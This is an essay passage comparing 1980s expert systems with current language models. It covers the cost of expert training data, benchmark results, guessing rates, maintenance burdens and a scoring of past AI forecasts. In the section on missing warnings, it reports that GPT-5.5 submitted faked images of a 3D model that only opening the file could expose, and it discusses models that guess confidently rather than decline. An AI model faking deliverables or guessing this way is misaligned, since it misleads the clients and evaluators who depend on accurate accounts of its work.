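Most practice tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and a replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on such material. At the usual task prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

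The experts' pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) puts the top advertised rate for attorneys at $400. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open positions with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median rate was $300 at the best-paying company and $24 at the lowest-paying.

Nobody has good statistics on total spending. *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, reports rough estimates, from investors and people in the industry, that spending exceeded $10 billion that year, with most of it coming from about five companies. If an hour of this work costs $100, which is only a guess, $10 billion pays for 100 million hours, or about 50,000 working years. Lenat's team put about 2,000 working years into Cyc over nearly four decades. Even if half the money went on the suppliers'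 overheads and profits, developers would have bought more than ten times that much human labour in one year.

People disagree about how this compares with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain think computing costs far more than practice tasks, and cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* argues the opposite, but it compares the cost of all expert data with the cost of computing for only the later stages of training, which is much smaller than the total.

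Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* explains why developers might pay more for well-made tasks. Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a million tokens cost $15. The attempts in one training run cost 64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480. If developers use the task in five runs, the total is $2,400, which is more than most tasks cost to buy, and a badly made task wastes all of it. Mechanize has an interest in selling expensive tasks, but the argument is sound if its assumptions are roughly right.

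### Whether each new skill needs its own experts

In 1979, R1 needed more new rules for special situations than it had needed for the basic job, because each rule covered only the cases its author had described. Training one of today's models on a practice task changes connections it uses for all its work, so training on one job may improve its performance on others. How well skills carry over matters more than how much developers spend in total, because if they carry over well, developers can eventually stop paying for experts in each new field.

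Developers' purchases suggest that skills carry over only partly. They began with practice tasks in mathematics and coding, then moved on to expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but help less with other abilities. Still, a developer might buy bookkeeping tasks because they are the quickest way to improve a model's bookkeeping, even if the model would eventually have become as good without them.

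Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, published more direct evidence in June 2026. On document-analysis tasks that its investors consider trivial, the best available models scored about 50 percent. Instructions written by the firm's experts raised the scores, but they stayed below 80 percent. Bridgewater attributed the limit to judgement that its experts could not fully put in writing. It then trained a freely downloadable Chinese model on examples the experts had labelled. That model scored 84.7 percent, at about one-fourteenth of the running cost.

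This agrees with Michie's view that experts are better at giving examples than at explaining what they do. It also shows that the models had not learned this skill from general training, although that training presumably included a great deal of writing about finance. A firm's own way of reading a document may never have been written down.

The best evidence that skills do carry over comes from a test of freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for operating a computer, receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished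 work.

Three people then compare each result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first judged each project against a list of written criteria, but work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. When evaluators judged the work as a whole, they agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time. Here too, people could recognise good work more reliably than they could define it, which is a reason to doubt how much a model can learn from the written criteria that developers buy.

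In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six of 240 projects, a rate of 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

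Some of the improvement came from the software around the models. Xinzhiyuan's *AI Workers Ranked* (2026), a Chinese account of the mid-2026 results, describes a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget for each project was up to $150 for Fable 5 and up to $50 for the other models.

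An expert system would have needed a separate knowledge base for each of the 23 kinds of work, and probably several for some of them. The researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, so developers could not have trained on them. But developers may well have bought practice tasks in the same kinds of work, so we can't tell from the results which skills carried over from other training and which were taught directly by experts. To find out, a developer would have to leave one kind of work out of the training and measure how much the model improved at it anyway. Developers have probably run such comparisons, but most of this work isn't public.

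There are also many jobs where nobody has measured the models' skill. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public tests of AI agents to the 18,797 tasks that make up American occupations, and found that the tests covered 924 of them. Mercor would profit from building more tests, so it has a reason to overstate the gap, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

On this evidence, teaching a model a new skill takes much less expert work than it did when McDermott was writing rules, though specialised skills still require some. An expert's labels can now improve a model that already reads, writes and calculates, whereas R1 started with nothing.

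### Unfamiliar problems and missing warnings

Language models handle unfamiliar cases far better than expert systems did, but they have improved much less at giving a warning when they can't.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. MYCIN could not have begun such a game, because it had no terms to describe one. The result is strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have seen. But a game responds to every move, so the player quickly finds out when an idea is wrong, whereas in ordinary work that feedback often doesn't come until a client complains.

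Models do less well when they have to find out what a job requires. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested them on regular work at their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier, smaller attempt.

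Language models may also give a different answer when someone rewords a question. Expert systems avoided this problem by accepting only a fixed vocabulary. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index, from a firm that tests AI models, includes a test that moves or rewords the options in a decision, or negates the question, to check whether the model still makes the same choice.

The same firm measures how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions in 42 subjects, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. One question is about the heat content of coal coke, and the right answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct and 28 is wrong. The model can't search for the answer, and its instructions are to reply only if it is confident, because declining is better than being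 wrong.

The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its guessing rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50 percent. A high rate means that when the model lacks the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining. Most of its answers may still be right.

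Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (both 2026) give the rates for late 2026. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon are Google's models.

| Model | Fully correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025, older questions) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
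| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Above 65% | 59% | Below 21% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score from the firm, which is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong, is 48. Combined with its guessing rate of 50 percent, this means it got about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra got more questions right than Opus 5.5, so it got at most about 21 percent of all the questions wrong.

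Opus 5.5 thus answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about one in five of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Carbon. Carbon may be the better choice for a user who can't check the answers, like a doctor asking MYCIN which antibiotic to prescribe.

Jackson and colleagues partly blame the way developers test their models. On an ordinary test, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing. A model with a 20 percent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so training for such tests encourages it to guess. If a wrong answer subtracts a point, as in the firm's overall score, the same guess loses 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average.

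The cause was different with MYCIN, whose builders could exclude a case such as cholera only if they thought of it in advance. Argon's guessing rate of 4 percent shows that developers can train a model to decline to answer even on subjects they never listed. Whether they do so is largely their choice, and guessing rates have not fallen steadily. The rate for OpenAI's best model fell from 81 percent in 2025 to 50 percent in October 2026, then rose to 59 percent with its successor in November. Google's rose from 4 to 11 percent when Carbon replaced Argon. The figures from 2025 are only roughly comparable with later ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had since removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones.

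It is also easier to recognise that one doesn't know a fact than to recognise that a long piece of work has gone wrong. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 35.7 percent of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 17.6 percent included corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their own work. Later agents check more, but the problem persists. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional model, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the model.

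### Keeping models current

XCON's maintainers changed half its rules every year, but they could find and read each rule they changed. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of connection strengths, with no separate entry for each fact, so when a law or a price changes after training, nobody can simply find the old fact and edit it. The developer can train the model further on newer text and release another version, or the user can supply the new fact with the question.

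Supplying facts this way is called retrieval. For example, a shop might keep its returns policy in a document. When a customer writes in, a search program finds the relevant passage and adds it to the model's input, and the model uses it to write a reply. If the shop cuts the returns period from 30 days to 14, an employee edits the document and the next customer gets the new answer. DEC had gained something similar by keeping component descriptions separate from XCON's rules, but a programmer still had to put each description into a fixed form, whereas a language model can use the document that the staff already read.

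People still have to maintain the documents, because the search may find the old policy if it is still in the collection. The model's own knowledge matters too. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs to understand a field's abbreviations to search it well, and that a model that misjudges what it knows may fail to search when it should. A model with a high guessing rate can therefore give a customer an outdated answer even when the right document is available.

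Retrieval keeps facts current but doesn't protect a company from frequent changes in the model itself. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon did slightly better than Carbon, took about 40 percent less time and cost about 17 percent less per task at standard prices. Carbon's price was also due to double when its introductory discount ended on 30 November. A company that had just set up its systems around Carbon therefore had good reasons to switch.

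But a newer model can be worse at some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's general index but three points lower on its index of coding agents. Most of the drop came from a test of questions about software, where the new model left out important facts more often. A company that relied on such answers would have made its product worse by upgrading.

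An engineer who edited one of XCON's rules at least knew which rule had changed. A company that switches models gets no list of the differences, so it has to rerun its own test cases, as the Stanford group did overnight with MYCIN. It may then have to rewrite its instructions to the model, as programmers already often do with the rule files for their coding tools.

Nobody seems to have measured what companies spend on this rework, but published testing costs give some idea. Running one task on the Artificial Analysis index costs $6.44 with Neon and $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5. Each run of 500 test cases of similar difficulty would cost about $3,200 with Neon or $5,000 with Claude Opus 5.5, which is small compared with the salaries of DEC's maintenance staff.

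Judging the results can take much more labour. Each evaluation in the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average, and every project needed three. Testing one new agent on all 240 projects would therefore take trained people about 137 hours, and testing all four of Google's new models would have taken about 14 working weeks. Software can't yet do this reliably. Xinzhiyuan reports that automatic judges tuned on older models overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, although they ranked the models in roughly the right order. Few companies need such a thorough check, and many tasks have answers that a program can verify.

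DEC paid for all of XCON's upkeep, while a model developer today spreads the cost of retraining over millions of users. Small companies that could never have employed a team like DEC's can therefore afford upkeep, but the developer decides when the model changes. A company that runs a downloadable model, as Bridgewater did, can keep it unchanged for as long as it likes. When a better model appears, the company can reuse the examples its experts labelled.

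| Failure | Mechanism in expert systems | Mechanism in language models | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Experts had to state their knowledge as rules, and each rule covered only the cases it described | Text supplies most knowledge, and experts add examples, grading criteria and practice tasks for particular jobs | Rough estimates of over $10 billion spent in 2025; Bridgewater's examples beat its written instructions | Total spending is growing, but each skill appears to need less expert work |
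| Brittleness | A case had no matching rule or term, and the program could not detect this | Training has not prepared the model for a case, and ordinary tests reward guessing | Remote Labor Index up from 2.5% to 41.3%; guessing rates from 4% to 59% | Rapid improvement on unfamiliar work, uneven progress on giving warning |
| Maintenance | Rules interacted through a shared memory, so one change could upset others | Facts date from training, and a new version can change any of the model's behaviour | Four Google models in seven weeks; GPT-6.2 Sol three points worse on coding | Facts are easier to update, but users have to recheck their systems more often |

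## How the forecasts of the 1980s turned out

Forecasters of the 1980s often gave dates, sales figures or both for what they expected of expert systems, so we can score their forecasts if we can find out what happened, which is usually the hard part. In a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) learned little from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, because many were too vague to judge and information about the outcomes was hard to find. Forecasts about expert systems were mostly more definite and covered shorter periods, but even their market figures are difficult to check.

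### Japan's plan for 1992

The best-known hopeful forecast appeared in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, about Japan's ten-year project. In *Creative Computing* (1984), they wrote that Japan planned to package and sell knowledge as other nations sell energy, food or manufactured goods. According to Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, Feigenbaum also warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the American government invested massively in expert systems.

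The project ended without the expected breakthrough, and no Japanese trade in packaged knowledge appeared. The warning is harder to judge, because the American government did respond with funding. But DARPA later cut its spending, and Japan still did not overtake the American computer industry.

Much of the argument depended on faster computers. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought that a large enough increase in speed would change people's lives qualitatively, as cars and jets had. Weizenbaum's review in The New York Review of Books describes the Japanese hope of drawing inferences extremely fast from large stores of knowledge. Faster computers eventually transformed AI through neural networks, but speed was seldom the main obstacle for expert systems, which still needed rules from experts. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had treated a well-funded plan as a forecast, and the plan concentrated on speed.

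### A $4.2 billion market

Gaines reproduces a 1985 projection that worldwide enthusiasm for AI would increase sales from $719 million that year to $4,245 million by 1990. Sales of expert systems were projected to grow elevenfold, from $74 million to $810 million. The largest item projected for 1990 was computers built for AI, at $1,570 million.

Total sales had roughly doubled every year from 1981 to 1984, and the projection assumed that growth would slow from 57 percent in 1986 to 32 percent in 1990. But the trend behind it covered only a few years and started from $55 million. Many early buyers were only trying out the tools, and a company that buys one copy to test it may never buy another.

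Gaines concluded in 2000 that the projected industry did not seem to have materialised. Teknowledge, which had expected to sell between $3 million and $6 million in 1983, was still in business with revenue of $12 million, growth that barely kept up with inflation. But Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a standard AI textbook that puts the industry at "billions of dollars in 1988". That would make the $2,380 million projected for that year about right, but the textbook's total included robots, which the projection did not list.

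Estimates for expert systems alone are also hard to reconcile. The 1985 projection was $145 million for 1986, but market researchers' later estimates of US spending that year ranged from $400 million to $1 billion. The estimates probably covered different things, since a company's spending on hardware or its own programmers is not income for a seller of shells.

The most useful check comes from Paul Harmon's newsletter, which estimated sales from information the companies supplied. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) puts the 1989 income of American tool suppliers, including their consulting, at $104.7 million. The 1985 projection for expert systems in 1989 was $570 million. A rival firm's figures were about twice Harmon's, but even doubling his total gives less than 40 percent of the projection. Harmon counted only American suppliers and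 left out software houses that did expert systems work, so we can't say exactly how large the error was, but it is clearer that the projection was too high. It also had sales of expert systems growing by 42 percent in 1990, shortly before the market contracted.

### Harmon's own predictions

Harmon published his projections for 1989 beside what he thought had happened. Mid-sized tools ran on personal computers and workstations and mostly cost $5,000 to $8,000.

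| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Projected for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized | 3,500 | 7,000 | About 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | About 237 |
| Lisp-based | 900 | 1,100 | About 970 |

When Harmon projected sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools, he believed that Americans had bought 4,500 in 1988, so he was expecting growth of 56 percent. He later realised that some of those sales were European and cut the 1988 figure to 3,500. The same growth from the corrected figure would have given about 5,400. His projection was 2,500 tools too high, and about 1,600 of that error came from overestimating sales in 1988 and only about 900 from overestimating growth.

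Mainframe tools brought in about $22 million, compared with the $25 million he had projected. The number of copies fell 41 percent short of his projection, but income fell only 12 percent short because suppliers earned more per copy than he had expected.

Harmon also marked 11 written predictions for 1989, and generously gave himself eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. For example, he predicted that the makers of Lisp machines and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear" that year. He marked this right, although by his own count sales of Lisp tools had risen slightly, partly because he had widened the category. He also counted his prediction of slow market growth as right, even though he had projected that sales of mainframe tools would more than double.

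He then made bolder predictions for 1990, declaring that "the AI winter is over", that the weaker suppliers were gone or failing, and that the rest would soon have some prosperous years. He forecast that tool sales would rise from $80.5 million to $108.5 million. He again expected suppliers to sell 400 mainframe tools, a number they had just failed to reach. He thought 1991 and 1992 would be better still, but the market shrank.

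Harmon was more perceptive about where the technology would end up. He expected companies to stop buying separate tools for experiments and build rules into their everyday computing, which they did under the name of business rules. By 2000, Neuron Data, one of the suppliers in his survey, had become Blaze Software and was selling business rules software that used technology from its old expert system shell. But Harmon got the date wrong, and the suppliers he expected to prosper needed the change to come when he predicted.

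### The 1984 panel on the "dark ages"

Some researchers worried about a collapse while the market was still growing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion at the 1984 AAAI conference. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the discussion by describing a worst case for the next five years. John McDermott, who had built R1, was also on the panel.

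| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles fail and the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses | DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and redirected its computing research, though speech recognition went well |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project disappointed, but ran for its planned ten years |
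| Every start-up fails | LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993, but Teknowledge survived |
| Large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest | Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine in 1991 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Money became scarcer, but research continued |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

Haigh writes that by the end of the decade this was happening "just as described". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) similarly dates the new AI winter to about five years after the warning. The warning was right about the general direction, but several of its details were too extreme and others happened later than predicted.

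More importantly, Drew McDermott told the audience that he thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely. A milder version is roughly what happened, so his forecast was wrong. He deserves credit for identifying the danger and urging researchers to discipline themselves, but people who cite him as a prophet leave out his own estimate.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA, another panellist, correctly predicted a shake-out among expert system companies and makers of AI machines. He also expected government funding to continue and probably increase, but it didn't. When someone in the audience brought up DARPA's cuts to speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of a repeat at nil.

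John McDermott doubted that disappointment would make people withdraw their support. He reasoned that a customer who got a useful but less impressive system than expected would become better informed and try again. He also predicted that the list of working systems would be much longer within a few years, and he was right. But he underestimated how readily companies and funders would abandon a technology that partly worked.

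Roger Schank of Yale came closest to predicting how the trouble would start. He pointed out that large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had little training in the field, and he expected these groups to disappoint their employers. He thought the companies' presidents would then complain to the Defense Department, which would cut research funding. Many companies did lose interest, but there is no good evidence that their complaints caused DARPA's cuts.

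B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University objected to the idea that running 30,000 rules on a faster computer would be enough. Similar thinking lay behind the Fifth Generation project. He hoped for an "AI dusk" instead of a winter, in which useful techniques would separate from AI and researchers would return to research. This described what happened to business rules and much university work better than Drew McDermott's forecast did.

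The renaming that later looked like a sign of collapse began during the boom. A member of the audience from a very large company said his group was trying to drop the terms "AI" and "expert systems" to keep expectations under control.

### Butler Cox in 1983 and 1987

Butler Cox, a London consultancy that advised large companies on computing, made one of the best cautious forecasts. In 1983 it told members of its research service that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing within the next five years, and advised most of them to try only small experiments. Butler Cox's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) judged that forecast correct. The firm was judging its own forecast, but its 1987 survey supports the conclusion, since only 13 percent of the 104 members who replied had an expert system in operation.

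Butler Cox then changed its advice. Another 62 percent of its members had systems in development, in trials or at the experimental stage, and it now recommended that leading companies act while they could still gain an advantage. It repeated forecasts that European spending would grow five- to tenfold by 1992, which would have required growth of 31 to 47 percent a year from 1986.

Butler Cox had evidence that should have made it hesitate. It reported that *New Scientist* had run the headline "Expert systems: the bubble bursts" in December 1986, and that the head of the Alvey programme had since lowered his predictions for 1990. It also admitted that only a few systems were bringing substantial benefits. Some of its evidence for progress is hard to believe. Suppliers claimed 4,400 applications, 3,500 of them from just two companies. Butler Cox wrote that nearly a third of the applications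 had at least 5,000 rules or the equivalent, when XCON had 6,200 after years of work by a large team.

The forecasters' main mistake was to assume that most trials would become working systems. McDermott had made a similar mistake when he guessed that R1's prototype had half the knowledge it needed. A trial usually covers the easy cases and leaves out maintenance, so a survey full of trials is weak evidence of how many systems companies will eventually use.

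### What the sceptics got right and wrong

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers claimed, without giving a date, that programs built on experts' rules would never get past competence. They were right to doubt that rules would lead to general intelligence, but MYCIN's blinded test had already suggested that such programs could get past competence at some narrow jobs.

Hubert Dreyfus had been criticising AI since 1965. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's first report to be poor, but after reading it he decided that it was largely correct about the methods of the time, for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he can't know whether he would have believed it in 1965, when most experts dismissed it. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Neural networks also run on digital computers,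 so a reader who took his wording literally would have drawn a much stronger conclusion than his argument supported.

Elaine Rich made this mistake about neural networks in her 1983 textbook, taking the failure of existing training methods as a reason to ignore the whole approach. She wrote that of the many attempts to build learning programs from a random network, "none of them have met with any degree of success", and left the subject out. This was a fair view of the results most AI researchers knew about. But a network trained by backpropagation usually starts with random connection strengths, and that method became well known in 1986.

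Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1964 criticism of machine translation and John Pierce's 1969 criticism of speech recognition were still influential in the 1980s. Both men thought that doing these tasks well would require something like a human understanding of what the words meant. Gaines compares their doubts with the products of 2000, when speech recognition was routine office software and anyone could translate a page for free on the web. *Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a 1994 conference, had already described remarkable success at translating restricted text such as company manuals.

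This is stronger evidence against Pierce than against Bar-Hillel. IBM's speech group had succeeded without any such understanding, whereas web translation in 2000 was still crude. Gaines tried it on Wittgenstein's line that we must be silent about what we cannot speak of, and got "about which one cannot speak, over it one must be silent". That is understandable with some effort, but it isn't good translation. Bar-Hillel's doubts about quality remained justified for decades, until neural networks trained on large amounts of text began to translate well.

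Schank's doubts came from his own failed forecast. He told the 1984 panel that ten years earlier he had expected to solve certain problems within ten years, and that he now thought he might not solve them in fifty. He didn't list the problems, but his group worked on getting computers to understand language. If he meant problems in that area, fifty years was too pessimistic for the field as a whole, since language models could do much of what his group was attempting within forty.

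| Forecast | Score | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| *The Fifth Generation* (1983) | Wrong | Treating a funded plan as a forecast |
| AI market of $4.2 billion by 1990 (1985) | Probably much too high, and wrong about continued growth | Extending a short sales trend |
| Harmon on sales in 1989 and 1990 | Too high | Extending a short trend from a wrong starting figure |
| Harmon on rules in everyday computing (1990) | Right about the method | Wrong date |
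| Butler Cox (1983) | Right | None |
| Butler Cox (1987) | Too hopeful | Reading trials as if half the job were done |
| Drew McDermott (1984) | Right about the danger | Thinking even a milder collapse unlikely |
| The Dreyfus brothers (1986) | Mostly right about rules | Setting the limit too low in narrow fields |
| Rich (1983) | Wrong in the long run | Treating the limits of early methods as limits of neural networks |
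| Bar-Hillel (1964) and Pierce (1969) | Right for years, then wrong | Treating one method's limits as limits of machines |

The hopeful forecasts failed within about ten years, while some of the sceptics' mistakes took much longer to show. This is partly because optimists usually gave a date by which a machine would do a job, so their forecasts could be checked then. A prediction that no machine will do a job can be proved wrong only once a machine does it. Anyone assessing both sides in 1995 would therefore have judged the sceptics too favourably.

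### Studies of larger collections

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Just over a third of those 95 put it 16 to 25 years ahead. By 2012, fifteen of the dates had passed without human-level AI, and these failed forecasts had much the same spread as the others. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

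That inference is weaker than it looks, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if it named an earlier date. A long-range forecast made in 1990 could not yet have failed, however bad it was. The failed forecasts therefore include too many short-range ones for a fair comparison.

Another of their results, that experts' forecasts look just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, taking it to show whether the forecaster was an expert. Some people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both the expert and non-expert groups.

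When AI Impacts and Armstrong sorted the forecasters by background, 27 percent of AI researchers' forecasts put the arrival of AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 54 percent of forecasts from researchers working specifically on general AI and 47 percent from futurists. The number of forecasts is small, but the people most committed to general AI seem to have favoured that range most. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that forecasters sometimes mean different events when they predict that AI will arrive.

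The collections also depend on which forecasts people noticed. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 individual forecasts in a related collection came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or one set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection had ties to some of these groups.

The search behind that collection found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser concluded that the hype of the 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow programs. He is probably right about business, but the three forecasts don't include the decade's most detailed general AI claim, Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 plan for human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. It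 may have been left out because it concerned knowledge rather than every human ability.

Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In 1972, Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27 percent expected human-level computing systems within 20 years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50. A 1970 *Life* magazine article is better known. It quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which he denied saying. The article also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon alone for months.

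*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) suggests that most AI forecasts did badly because their targets were loosely defined. It cites a chess forecast from a 1995 textbook as an exception, because chess has an accepted rating scale that made it possible to measure how far computers still had to go. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

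## Testing today's forecasts against the errors of the 1980s

Forecasts of general AI now differ by more than twenty years. Most forecasters hold more careful views than their reputations suggest.

### What forecasters now expect

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI could go from automating all programming to far surpassing people during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and it falls after the most likely year if the forecaster also allows for a long delay.

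Since then the group has graded its own work and moved its dates both earlier and later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

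By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected events to move faster still. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that an AI researcher better than any human team would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might then fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposed a general pause but proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This proposal suggests that he expected models to do much of that work soon. Like Feigenbaum in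 the 1980s, he has a financial interest in the technology he promotes, though he is also asking the government to regulate it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, its panel estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on other forecasts. Both dates assume that this happens this century, so they leave out the chance that it takes longer. The panel also answered before the autumn's results.

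Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI's effects to spread slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), so the title is less dismissive than it sounds. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compared AI to the industrial revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years.

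Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable beyond what their training covered and need explicit symbolic reasoning alongside them. When a graph of AI progress became popular in 2025, he objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* that an intriguing graph doesn't necessarily mean very much.

Haigh (2025) drew directly on the 1980s in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*. He warned that calling language models "artificial intelligence" leads customers to expect abilities the models lack. He thought investors were relying on faith that bigger models would reach general intelligence, because few companies had yet shown large savings.

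Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, expectations prove unrealistic, so funding dries up and researchers stop using the technology's name, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology can do and use it as one component of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator hopes for realism and considers it by far the most likely outcome, but does not rule out explosion.

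### METR's time horizons

Much of the argument about when general AI will arrive concerns a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. The best models in March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

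*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from March 2025 would have given a forecast of about six hours. The tasks have changed, so the comparison is rough, but that forecast would have been too low, whereas the 1985 forecasts of AI sales, which also extended a short trend, were far too high.

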